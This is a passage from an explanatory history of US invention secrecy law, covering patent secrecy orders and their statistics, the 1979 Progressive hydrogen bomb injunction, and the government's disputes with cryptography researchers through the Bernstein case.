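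The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group that atomic scientists founded in 1945, publishes the Patent Office's yearly counts of each type in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office issued 674 new orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Of these, 355 were Type 1, which the listing labels "export control", and 103 were Type 2 orders for classified information, nearly all of them in 2024. In 1979, more than four-fifths of new orders covered applications that arrived with classification markings. The comparison is rough, since some of the 179 Type 3 orders from 2020 to 2024 may also involve classified material. Even so, about half of recent orders seem to restrict the export of information that was not already classified.

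The patent office still examines an application under a secrecy order. If the examiner finds the invention patentable, the office tells the applicant that it would grant a patent but for the order, and withholds the patent until the order ends. At the end of September 1977, it had 2,802 such applications. If the examiner issues a final rejection, the inventor must appeal to keep the application alive, but the office normally will not schedule a hearing until the order ends. An agency can ask the Commissioner to seal an application so that not even examiners with clearances can read it. The Defense Department had two such cases in 1980, and its witnesses could not explain what an agency had to show to have an application sealed.

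An inventor can petition for permission to disclose the invention to particular people, or to have the order modified or lifted. The Patent Office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. The 2025 notice estimates about 20 petitions a year to disclose or modify and five to lift an order, compared with more than 6,000 orders in force.

The Act also gives the owner of an application the right to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Patent Office regulations allow an appeal only after a petition has been denied. The regulations restored a requirement that the House subcommittee had removed from the 1951 bill. An Assistant Commissioner defended it in 1980 by saying that the most knowledgeable people should decide first. Only three appeals had reached the Commerce Department since 1958, and each time the order ended before the Secretary ruled. That was a good result for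 the three inventors, but it meant that no Secretary had ever said whether an order was justified.

### Contractors and John Does

Most inventors who receive secrecy orders expect them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the majority of orders apply to inventions developed with government support. For example, Conductron, a Michigan company, made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 warplane, and in November 1963 the Patent Office put its patent application under a secrecy order. The tiles were classified because laboratory analysis might have revealed how well they absorbed radar.

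Conductron could still sell the tiles to the Air Force, but it could not tell most engineers in government or industry that the material existed. By 1970 it had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap. Destroying the scrap would have taken a blast furnace, and the residue would have made the furnace classified too. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because the technology had advanced, but the secrecy order lasted until February 1975.

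Some contractors even gained from secrecy. At the time, a patent lasted 17 years from the day it was issued, so a company could collect royalties under licence while a secrecy order was in force and still have the full 17 years afterwards. An official of the wartime Petroleum Administration warned in 1943 that secrecy orders were in effect extending patent monopolies.

John Doe orders cover inventions in which the government has no property interest, and they fall on people in a much weaker position. David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, devised an explosive with a rubber binder. By his account, he applied for a patent in July 1955 because the United Mine Workers union was ready to finance production. The order arrived in March 1956 and stopped him from describing the explosive to anyone new, which ended the union's interest. It lasted about a year, and Moore never learned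 which agency had asked for it. The standard notice did not name the agency until the Patent Office changed the form in April 1980.

The number of John Doe orders varies widely from year to year. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) reported 21 among 139 new orders in fiscal year 2013. Its later notices list 39 of 132 in 2017 and 43 of 85 in 2018. From 2020 to 2024 the yearly numbers were 21, 29, 1, 25 and 0, a total of 76 out of 674 new orders. The swings could come from changes in what private inventors filed or in how officials sorted the orders, since an order counts as a John Doe order only if officials find no government interest.

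### Compensation

An inventor can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes, for the government's use of the invention, or for both. The inventor can file a claim with the agency that requested the order from the time the Patent Office finds the application otherwise ready for a patent until six years after the patent issues. If they cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Instead of filing a claim with the agency, the inventor can wait for the patent and then sue.

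Few people have used this right. A witness told the House committee in 1980 that the Defense Department had received 29 claims since 1945. It had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. One had led to a private relief bill in Congress, five were in litigation and five were still pending. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board and its predecessor, the wartime Army and Navy board, had requested 41,432 secrecy orders between 1940 and July 1980.

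Most orders cover government or contractor inventions, whose owners may lose little, so the small number of claims is weaker evidence of unfairness than it looks. Other inventors face serious obstacles. Defence agencies argued that an order did no damage if the government was the only intended customer and never used the invention. An inventor who hopes to sell to commercial buyers has to prove the value of something the order kept those buyers from seeing. The committee also noticed that officials thought an order still applied to an idea after the inventor had abandoned the application, but that the idea had no value they could recognize for compensation until the Patent Office found it patentable.

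The large settlements are poor evidence of what an inventor could get for secrecy alone. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus licence payments, and General Electric received $1.275 million in 1977, of which $875,000 was for a future licence. Both cases concerned radar inventions that the government had used, and the secrecy orders lasted only from 1941 to 1945.

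### Filing abroad and breaking an order

The rule on foreign filing is the part of the law that matters to most inventors. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file for a patent abroad until six months after filing a US application. The US application counts as a request for the licence. After six months, the inventor can file abroad without a licence unless the invention is under a secrecy order.

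The defence agencies therefore have about six months to act before a description can lawfully reach a foreign patent office. Screening delays can use up much of that time. In January 1980, after the Patent Office had added a processing step without enough staff, about 27,000 applications were waiting for security screening, or 64 working days of work. The office suspended the step, and by the end of March the backlog was down to 18,000.

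Under the later sections of the U.S. Code chapter, someone who files abroad without a licence can lose the right to an American patent, although the Patent Office can grant a licence retroactively for an honest mistake. The office expects 144 petitions for retroactive licences a year, and nearly 7,000 from people who want a licence quickly and have not yet filed in the United States. It therefore handles far more requests about licences than about secrecy orders.

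If someone breaches a secrecy order, the Commissioner can treat the invention as abandoned from the day of the breach, and the owner then forfeits any claim against the government over it. Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention also faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, the maximums Congress set in 1941. The ban does not apply to officials acting within their authority, or to people acting with those officials' written permission. A Justice Department lawyer testified in 1980 that the government had never prosecuted anyone under the criminal provision. The threat of losing the patent may be enough to deter an inventor who wants one, but it does not deter someone who has already given up on getting it.

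### Renewal, war and emergency

A peacetime order expires after one year unless the agency that requested it notifies the Patent Office of an "affirmative determination" that the national interest still requires secrecy. The office must then renew the order for another year. The Act sets no limit on the number of renewals and does not require the agency to give the inventor reasons.

The yearly review does not apply during a war or a declared national emergency. A wartime order lasts until a year after hostilities end, and an order in force during an emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950, so reviews were suspended from the Act's first day.

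The Korean War ended in 1953, but the emergency continued until the National Emergencies Act of 14 September 1976 terminated existing emergencies, with effect two years later. The Patent Office therefore counted the 1950 emergency as over on 14 September 1978, and the extra six months ran out on 14 March 1979. An order that survived the general release of November 1945 could have stood for 33 years without anyone having to justify it. Some orders came close, including those on three applications filed in 1933 and 1936, which had been secret since 1947 at the request of the National Security Agency, and one filed in 1940, which had been secret since 1942.

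During those last six months, the agencies had to review every outstanding order, and they renewed 3,300. The House committee does not say how many orders were in force just before this review, but it reports that the total had stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for the previous twenty years, after a peak of 6,149 at the end of 1958. If the total was still in that range, the agencies dropped roughly a fifth to a third of their orders. They may have thought some of these unnecessary for years, but nobody had required them to check until then.

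In 1951 the Navy lawyer M. O. Hayes told Congress that yearly review was impossible. The Patent Office nevertheless issued 2,856 renewals in the first nine months of fiscal year 1980, though Hayes may have been right to doubt that anyone could do the reviews carefully. The chairman of the patent board said that renewal of the two sealed applications was automatic and that nobody reviewed it.

The board's own rules also made orders easier to start than to stop. The Army, Navy or Air Force could request an order alone, but all three had to agree before the board would lift it. The board planned to tell the government's classification overseers that an order remains in effect "while any portion of the application is classified". Under that policy, one classified paragraph could keep an otherwise harmless invention secret.

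The emergency exception is still in the Act, and presidents have declared many national emergencies since 1979. On a plain reading, any of them could suspend the yearly review again, but the 2025 notice still describes one-year orders with renewals. This is probably because the National Emergencies Act requires a president to specify which emergency powers he is using, and declarations made to impose sanctions do not need to invoke patent secrecy. A president who did invoke section 181 could probably restore the 1952 arrangement.

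### How many orders are in force, and how slowly they end

The number of orders in force has risen every year since fiscal year 2015, when the Federation of American Scientists (2015) called the total of 5,579 the highest in more than a decade. The table gives Patent Office figures for fiscal years, which end on 30 September. The last column shows the number of orders rescinded during the year as a share of the number in force at the start of the year.

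| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | Share rescinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4,942 | 108 | 81 | 1.65% |
| 2015 | 5,579 | 95 | 36 | 0.65% |
| 2016 | 5,680 | 121 | 20 | 0.36% |
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 0.49% |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 1.33% |
| 2019 | 5,878 | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 0.10% |
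| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0.65% |

The 2019 total is the 2020 total minus the 45 orders issued in 2020, plus the eight rescinded that year. The 2023 total was already slightly above the 1958 peak of 6,149 but still well below the wartime level. The 356 new orders in 2024 were about two and a half times the 143 issued in 2011, which the Federation of American Scientists had described as the most since 1998. The Navy requested 168 of the 2024 orders and the Air Force 113. The Defense Technology Security Administration, which handles export controls for the Pentagon, requested 46, up from two the year before. The figures were published without an explanation.

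In principle, an order should lapse whenever an agency fails to renew it. But in every year from 2015 with complete figures, the total number of orders in force equals the previous year's total plus new orders minus rescissions. Either agencies almost never let an order lapse, or the Patent Office counts lapsed orders as rescinded. In both cases, the rescission figures include all the orders that ended.

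They can therefore be used to estimate how long an order lasts. If a constant share *r* of orders ends each year, the share of today's orders still in force after *n* years is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Half will remain when *n* = log 0.5 ÷ log (1 − *r*). In fiscal year 2017 agencies rescinded 28 of the 5,680 orders in force at the start, or about 0.5 percent. At that rate, half would still be in force after about 140 years. In 2006 they rescinded 81 of 4,915, which gives about 42 years.

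A single year's rate can make the result look better or worse than it should. The 2018 rate gives about 52 years, while the 2021 rate gives no end because agencies rescinded no orders that year. Combining 2015 to 2024, excluding 2019, gives about 150 years, close to the 2017 figure. Combining only 2020 to 2024 gives more than 250 years. Agencies rescinded 81 orders in those five years, the same number as in 2006 alone.

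The slow rate at which orders end also explains why the total rises even though new orders are rare compared with patent applications. If the government issued 100 new orders a year and 0.5 percent of existing orders ended each year, the total would rise until it reached 20,000, when 100 orders would end each year. With the 2006 number of new orders and rate of release, it would level off at about 6,500. The 2024 total was already close to that, so bringing it down would now require either fewer new orders or faster releases than in 2006.

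The estimate of 140 years is not a forecast, because it assumes that every order is equally likely to end in any given year, whatever its age or subject. That assumption is probably wrong. Moore's order lasted a year, while others were still in force after more than thirty. If agencies lift some orders quickly and keep others almost indefinitely, most of the orders in force at any time will be long-lasting ones. A new order would then be more likely to end soon than the estimate implies, and an old one less likely. In 1980 the House committee asked the Patent Office to report the ages of all orders more than ten years old. Those ages would allow a much better estimate, but the yearly totals don't include them.

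The end of a secrecy order does not guarantee that the public will get a patent to read. The Federation of American Scientists asked the Patent Office whether any invention released from secrecy in 2018 had since been patented, and the office said it had no record of any.

The estimate also assumes that agencies keep releasing orders at their usual pace, but twice they released them much faster. The review that ended in March 1979 seems to have removed at least 800 orders in six months. The general release of November 1945 lifted more orders in one day than were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024.

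## What happened when the secrecy laws were challenged?

Few people have fought either secrecy law in court. One magazine fought the Atomic Energy Act for six months in 1979, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Inventors have sued over patent secrecy orders several times, but for money rather than the right to speak. When officials tried to control research on codes, from the 1970s to the 1990s, they withdrew their orders or loosened their rules while the main legal questions were still open. The outcome of most of these disputes therefore depended more on what the government chose to give up than on court rulings.

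### How Morland wrote about the hydrogen bomb

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, asked Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force officer who had taken only a few science courses at university and had no security clearance. He and his editors believed that secrecy let insiders make weapons policy without public debate, and he decided to prove it by figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that if an amateur could do that, secrecy was keeping the information from American voters and not from foreign governments.

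DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) describe how he did this in *Born Secret*. All four were physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory. They had reviewed his draft and later helped his side in court, so they were not neutral, but they also set out the government's arguments at length.

Morland spent six months on the research. He compared diagrams in encyclopedias, read the Congressional Record, went on tours of weapons plants that the Department of Energy arranged, and asked people who worked in the field about his guesses. At a talk in a University of Alabama dormitory, he asked whether anyone knew how the bomb worked. One student's reply, though not quite correct, contained two of the ideas that the government later called secret. When Morland repeated the reply in a sworn statement, the government censored it.

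Two government experts told the court, in statements that Morland could not see, that he cited no public reference for many details and must have had guidance from someone with access to secret designs. Morland replied that he had not listed everyone he spoke to and had worked by elimination. The government never charged anyone with helping him. But he had interviewed many people in the weapons programme, so nobody can rule out that an employee revealed more than he should have.

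The government objected to about a fifth of the article, saying that this part revealed three secret concepts about how an atomic bomb sets off a much larger fusion explosion. The article gave no sizes or proportions, and the Argonne physicists found serious errors in the draft. They thought a country using it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. But one of them, George Stanford, told the magazine that publication might make the bomb seem less mysterious and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

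### The government's argument

A student who had received a draft for review gave it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens urged the editors not to print it, and when they refused, he sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the Department a copy, which arrived on 27 February 1979 with a request to check its accuracy. Officials replied that the draft contained Restricted Data. On 2 March an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, met the editors and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could be published. The editors declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

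The government's lawyers relied on the born-secret doctrine. They said the article might well be Morland's own work, but that this made no difference. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) quotes their brief, in which they argued that Congress wanted such information protected until the government could assess its importance and decide whether to classify it. They also argued that facts already public could become secret again if someone combined them in a way that revealed something new.

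James Goodale, a lawyer and an executive of the New York Times Company, replied that every invention combines facts that are already public. Under the government's theory, he wrote, any new idea in the atomic field would become government property as soon as someone had it. He also thought the Atomic Energy Act did not cover the press. It punishes anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data, and does not mention publishing. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, over a secret history of the Vietnam War, a trial judge had found that Congress used "communicate" and "publish" to mean different things in the Espionage Act. Goodale suspected that the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act had copied that law's wording.

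The government had better arguments than the born-secret doctrine. The Pentagon Papers were historical, while Morland was describing a weapon then in service. Unlike the Espionage Act, the Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed courts to issue injunctions. The United States had also promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. Officials were asking the magazine to delete only some technical passages, and it could still publish its criticism of secrecy. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, swore that the article described the essential design of the weapon and that he knew of no public source that did so.

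### The judge and the tests for prior restraint

The only federal judge in Madison was a friend of the magazine and stepped aside, so Judge Robert Warren heard the case in Milwaukee. On 9 March he issued a temporary order against publication, remarking that he would want to think hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda. On 26 March he held the main hearing and granted a preliminary injunction. A preliminary injunction lasts until the court reaches a final judgment, and to grant one the judge has to find that the side asking for it is likely to win.

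Two Supreme Court decisions governed prior restraint, which is when the government blocks publication in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court said that the ban on prior restraint had a few narrow exceptions, such as stopping the publication of troop movements or the sailing dates of transports in wartime. In the Pentagon Papers case, the Court voted six to three against stopping two newspapers from printing the documents. The justices in the majority did not agree on one test, but the best known comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who would let the government block publication only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

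Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, found that the article contained ideas vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He wrote that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but that it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. As an example, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked a basic point about the chain reaction. Other physicists took about a year to notice the mistake. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, about 26 years after the first American test.

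The magazine said other countries would get the bomb sooner or later. Warren accepted that this might be true but thought a delay could still matter, which was the government's strongest point. He recalled that Germany's V-2 rockets had come too late to change the course of the Second World War.

Warren then compared the harm from each possible mistake. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would infringe press freedom, but someone could correct the error later. If he wrongly allowed it, he might help cause a nuclear war that nobody could undo. Because of this "disparity of risk", he concluded that publishing the technical passages was like publishing troop movements in wartime. He added that the public did not need those passages to debate nuclear policy.

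Warren departs most from Stewart's test in his argument about risk. Stewart required near certainty of harm, however bad the harm might be. Warren let the size of the harm make up for doubt about whether it would happen. If the possible harm is the end of human life, almost any chance of it will outweigh the loss of a magazine article, and on that reasoning a court could ban a great deal of writing about dangerous technology. But a court that insists on near certainty will allow some publications that lead to disaster, because nobody can be nearly certain in advance what a foreign government will do with an idea.

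Warren found that the government had met Stewart's test, and did not acknowledge any conflict with it. He wrote in one finding that the article "could materially reduce the time" some countries needed to build the bomb, and in another that it "will result" in direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding them up. The second finding holds only if other countries' faster progress is itself the damage. Even then, it is hard to call the damage immediate, because a country would need years of work and a large industry to use the article.

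He dealt briefly with the Atomic Energy Act, holding that it was neither too vague nor too broad as applied to the case, and that "communicates, transmits or discloses" included publishing in a magazine. He called the Act the most vital difference between this case and the Pentagon Papers case, but held that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. His opinion never uses the phrases "born secret" or "classified at birth". He applied the Act to a private citizen's own research, which supports the doctrine, but only after finding that the research contained secrets whose release would do grave harm. He did not say whether the Act could silence someone whose discovery was harmless.

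The way Warren heard the evidence also favoured the government. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, because clearances would have limited what they could write, so they could not see the secret statements against them. Their lawyers got clearances but could not tell their clients what they had read. Warren decided the case on written statements, without cross-examination, and rejected a proposal for an independent panel of experts because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had.

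Before Judge Warren signed the injunction, he offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the press. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court. The magazine's lawyer replied that the editors would not negotiate over their First Amendment rights, according to the New Zealand newspaper Press, in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren said he was disappointed and had hoped to avoid a situation that might set a dangerous precedent.

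### How the case ended without a ruling

The government's lawsuit had confirmed that Morland was broadly right, as government lawyers admitted in a secret filing. Before the lawsuit, a foreign weapons designer who read the article could not have known whether to believe it. The four Argonne physicists complained about this confirmation to Senator John Glenn, and the Department of Energy classified their letter. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, published it anyway in June.

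Meanwhile, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two secret weapons reports from the 1950s on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and they had been available for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, since the government itself had released the secret.

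Warren refused on 15 June. He held that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and that recent newspaper and magazine articles about the bomb were too vague to count. He wrote that he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. This is a weak point in the ruling, because the government had to justify the ban and the judge gave it the benefit of the doubt. He also relied on a 1975 case, *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby*, in which an appeals court had held that classified information is not public until the government officially discloses it. But that case concerned a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed a promise of secrecy, and Morland had made no such promise.

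The magazine appealed, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, heard arguments in mid-September. By then the government had added the broader claim that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. Newspapers that had doubted the magazine in March now objected strongly to this claim. The *Chicago Tribune* warned that many public disputes depend on technical questions, so the government's argument would give weaker protection to the speech people needed most.

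A letter from a hobbyist then ended the case. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified. In August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy, setting out what he had deduced and asking why the government had not prosecuted well-known scientists who, he claimed, had revealed more. The Department classified this letter too, and obtained a court order that stopped the *Daily Californian* from printing it. On 16 September a small newspaper in Madison, the *Press Connection*, printed it. The next day the government moved to drop its case against *The Progressive*.

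The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The article appeared in the November issue, after a six-month ban.

Officials briefly considered prosecutions. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that officials suspected scientists at Argonne and at the Livermore weapons laboratory of passing on the contents of secret court papers, because parts of Hansen's letter resembled those papers. A senior Justice Department official told Babcock and O'Toole that prosecutors had used the Act in only one criminal case, against a spy. Some of the department's lawyers thought any case would be flawed, since the government had admitted releasing many of the same secrets by accident. In September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

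DeVolpi and colleagues argue that Hansen's letter let the government drop the case while leaving the born-secret doctrine intact. The timing fits, since the appeals judges had just heard the case and the government's position had become harder to defend. But the government had another reason to stop, because an injunction could no longer protect ideas that a newspaper had printed. Some people on the other side also wanted to avoid a ruling. Goodale had advised in March that it might be wiser not to push for a final decision, because the courts were growing less friendly to the press and the hydrogen bomb was a bad subject for a test case.

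Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions about classification. Other judges can cite it, and it is the only opinion to apply the Act's secrecy rules to a magazine. But no other court has to follow it, because it was one trial judge's preliminary decision and no higher court reviewed it. It also rested mainly on the danger of hydrogen bombs. No court has decided whether the government can make a harmless private discovery secret from birth, whether it can punish someone for publishing one, or whether facts that anyone can look up become secret when a writer combines them.

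### Lawsuits over secrecy orders

Patent secrecy orders have led to more lawsuits than nuclear secrecy law, but courts in these cases have ruled even less on free speech. The Invention Secrecy Act lets inventors sue for compensation, and nearly all of the cases are about who can claim it, where and for what.

The physicist Otto Halpern applied for a patent in 1945 on a way to hide objects from radar. In 1951 the Patent Office told him it would have allowed fourteen of his claims if not for a secrecy order. He asked the armed forces for compensation, and in April 1956, with the order still in force, he sued. The government objected that a trial would expose military secrets. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), the federal appeals court in New York held that Congress could not have meant to give inventors a right to compensation that secrecy made useless. It said the trial judge could hear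 the case behind closed doors if there was no substantial risk of a leak. This procedural ruling also matters to other inventors whose work is still secret.

The Farrand Optical Company gave a second manufacturer its engineering information for gun sights because the government asked it to. After the Air Force bought the other company's sights, Farrand sued the government in 1955 and won more than $650,000. In 1962, Dignan reported, an appeals panel reversed the decision by two votes to one. The majority thought Farrand should have sued in the Court of Claims, a separate court for claims against the government. The full appeals court then divided equally, which upheld the company's right to sue where it had. Judge Moore recounted this history in 1963.

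James Constant's case best shows what an ordinary inventor has to prove. In September 1969 he applied for a patent on a way of encoding radar signals to identify vehicles. The Patent Office issued a secrecy order in May 1970, on the recommendation of the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, according to *Constant v. United States*, a later ruling in his suit. He petitioned unsuccessfully for its removal, then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce in June 1971. The order ended that August, before the Secretary ruled, so his appeal was presumably one of the three mentioned earlier. He received his patent in 1972 and sued in 1978. He said that lenders had turned him down because of the order, and that customers had chosen rival systems because he could not show them his.

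The government mainly argued that the order had not delayed his patent, since it ended before the Patent Office was ready to grant one. It also said that he should have asked for permission to disclose the invention to particular people. It compared the order to a wartime safety regulation, which can cost people money without the government owing them anything. In 1980 the Court of Claims rejected all three arguments. Judge Davis wrote that Congress had probably meant to compensate everyone who could prove a loss from a secrecy order, whether or not the order had delayed the patent. He also wrote that an inventor can recover under the Act even if the government has not taken property in the constitutional sense.

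But Davis only allowed the suit to go ahead. Constant still had to prove actual damage, and Davis noted that witnesses at the 1951 hearing on the bill had expected courts to refuse speculative claims. Requiring proof of damage is reasonable where public money is at stake, since anyone can say an invention would have made a fortune, but such proof is hard to provide when the secrecy order has kept buyers away.

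Later inventors met other limits. Richard Weiss, who invented "smart wing skins" for aircraft, was under two secrecy orders and sued after the secrecy ended and he had his patent, according to Young's *Weiss v. United States* (2001). Alton Hornback applied in 1986 for a patent on a device for correcting the aim of a sensor. According to the law firm Finnegan, the Patent Office placed it under a secrecy order in 1987, and he did not receive the patent until 2000, the year after the order ended. He sought payment for the government's use of the device both during the order and after it ended. The trial court held that earlier litigation had already settled the claim for use during the order. On the claim for later use, an appeals court held that the Act covers only the government's use during the secrecy and damage from the order itself, according to FindLaw's *IP Matter Involving Suit Against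 US Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010).

Richard Cohen, an engineer at Honeywell, waited even longer for a patent on night-vision goggles that work with colour displays. He applied in 1985, and the Navy's secrecy order ended in 2000. The Patent Office then repeatedly rejected the company's old and new applications. The Court of Federal Claims, a trial court, ruled that there was no standing to seek compensation under the Act, according to Courthouse News' *Inventor Of Secret Goggles Can't Sue Government*.

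All of these inventors asked for money, and none of the cases produced a ruling on whether a secrecy order violates the First Amendment. Courts have considered how much the government must pay for secrecy, but not whether it had good reason to impose it. An inventor who wants to challenge an order directly has to keep quiet for as long as the case takes, and the agency can end the case at any time by lifting the order. In 1978 the government lifted two orders, both concerning codes, after loud protests.

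### The fight over cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics of making and breaking codes, and until the 1970s the National Security Agency had little outside competition in it. Then banks and computer companies began to need codes, and university researchers took up the subject. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if someone is listening to everything they send.

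The agency had serious reasons to worry. It reads foreign governments' messages, and it might lose that ability if those governments learned from American journals how to improve their codes. Published attacks on codes could also expose weaknesses in the ones the United States used. The agency could not easily explain which papers were dangerous, because the explanation would reveal which codes it could break. Researchers replied that private companies and citizens needed good codes too, and that nobody could test a code properly without publishing it.

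The first clash was over export controls. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the agency, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers before a conference it was sponsoring at Ithaca, New York. He warned that researchers who sent cryptography papers abroad without a licence might be breaking arms export rules, which covered technical data as well as weapons. The agency said he had written as a private member of the institute. Stanford's lawyers were still worried enough that Hellman presented two graduate students' work for them, since the university could more easily defend a professor.

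On 11 May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote to the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists and mathematicians to get approval before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. It added that a system of review before publication might be lawful if it had precise standards and proper safeguards. This advice did not bind any court.

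By then two inventors had received secrecy orders. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a cipher device he had developed with a grant from the National Science Foundation. The order, issued in April 1978, was especially awkward for a professor, who would normally discuss his work with students and colleagues. The head of his university, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the order had been lifted by mid-June.

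Seattle inventor Carl Nicolai and three partners had paid for their own work on a cheap scrambler that would keep telephone and citizens' band radio conversations private. Their order also arrived in April. They wanted to sell the device and had no university to defend them, so they complained to the press and Congress. The agency agreed to lift the order in October.

Both inventors got what they wanted without a ruling. The government never accepted that it lacked the power to issue the orders, and the law behind them did not change. Admiral Inman, the agency's director, blamed a middle-level employee for one of the orders. This suggests that the agency was careless in that case, so the outcome is weak evidence of what it would do with an invention that its leaders really wanted to suppress.

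Inman drew a different lesson from the affair. In an interview with the journal *Science* in October 1978, he raised the possibility of a law giving the government power over cryptography like its power over atomic energy. In a speech the following January, he argued that uncontrolled publication posed real dangers to the country. The restrictions he had in mind would have covered only a core of especially sensitive work, much less than the definition of Restricted Data covered, and would have given the courts a role. They would still have required private mathematicians to seek permission before publishing their own results.

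Congress did not pass such a law. Instead, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included academics and the agency's top lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers on cryptography to the agency before publishing them, and the agency could ask them to make changes or not to publish. An advisory committee would consider disagreements, but the author would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the agency had not shown any need for restraints on research outside the government.

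Some authors submitted papers during the 1980s, and the agency objected to few of them. A scheme like this avoids most of the constitutional problem, because the government cannot stop anyone from publishing. It also gave the agency early notice of new work, which may have been more useful to it than the power to object. But the scheme depended on goodwill, and anyone who expected an objection could ignore it. Researchers also faced pressure from the agency. In 1980 it had tried to take over the funding of part of a project by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of one of the best-known public codes, who had applied to the National Science Foundation. Adleman objected because he feared that the agency would then be able to restrict what he published.

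### Bernstein and encryption code

The export rules were still in place in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, sued over them. He had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in source code, the form of a computer program that people write and read. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and the department answered that Snuffle was a munition. The rules counted posting it on the internet as an export, because foreigners could download it.

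Bernstein sued in February 1995. A few months later the department told him he did not need a licence for the paper after all, though he still needed one for the code. This concession helped the government by removing the part of the case in which it was plainly restricting academic writing.

The government's lawyers then defended its control of the code. They argued that source code differs from a paper because a computer can run it, once another program has translated it, and that the rules targeted what the code did, not any idea it expressed. They also said judges should not second-guess decisions about foreign intelligence. These arguments had some force, and a federal judge in Washington had accepted much the same position in 1996 in *Karn v. Department of State*. The engineer in that case could export a book containing encryption code but needed a licence to export a disk with the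 same code. The distinction had a practical basis, since a foreign buyer in the 1990s would have had to type in or scan the code from the book.

In California, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. President Bill Clinton had already moved oversight of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules. Patel held in August 1997 that those rules were unconstitutional too.

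The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one in May 1999. The majority pointed out that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The dissenting judge thought that people mostly use encryption code for encryption, so a rule on exporting it was not really a rule about speech.

The majority relied on *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, rather than the test from the Pentagon Papers case, and did not ask whether Snuffle was dangerous. In *Freedman*, the Supreme Court held that a licensing system for speech must have short deadlines and give the applicant a quick route to a judge, and that the censor must go to court and prove the case. The encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm time limit and excluded the courts. Under this reasoning, the government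 could perhaps have kept the controls by writing them more carefully, as its own lawyers had suggested in 1978. The same test would be awkward for patent secrecy orders, because the inventor must ask the agency to lift the order and no judge reviews whether it is justified.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people post publicly available encryption source code on the internet without a licence if they notified the government. The court then sent the case back to Patel. Encryption had become essential to online commerce and was widely available abroad, so the government had reasons to relax its rules that were unrelated to Bernstein. But by relaxing them before the rehearing, it also avoided a decision that would have bound every federal court in the western states.

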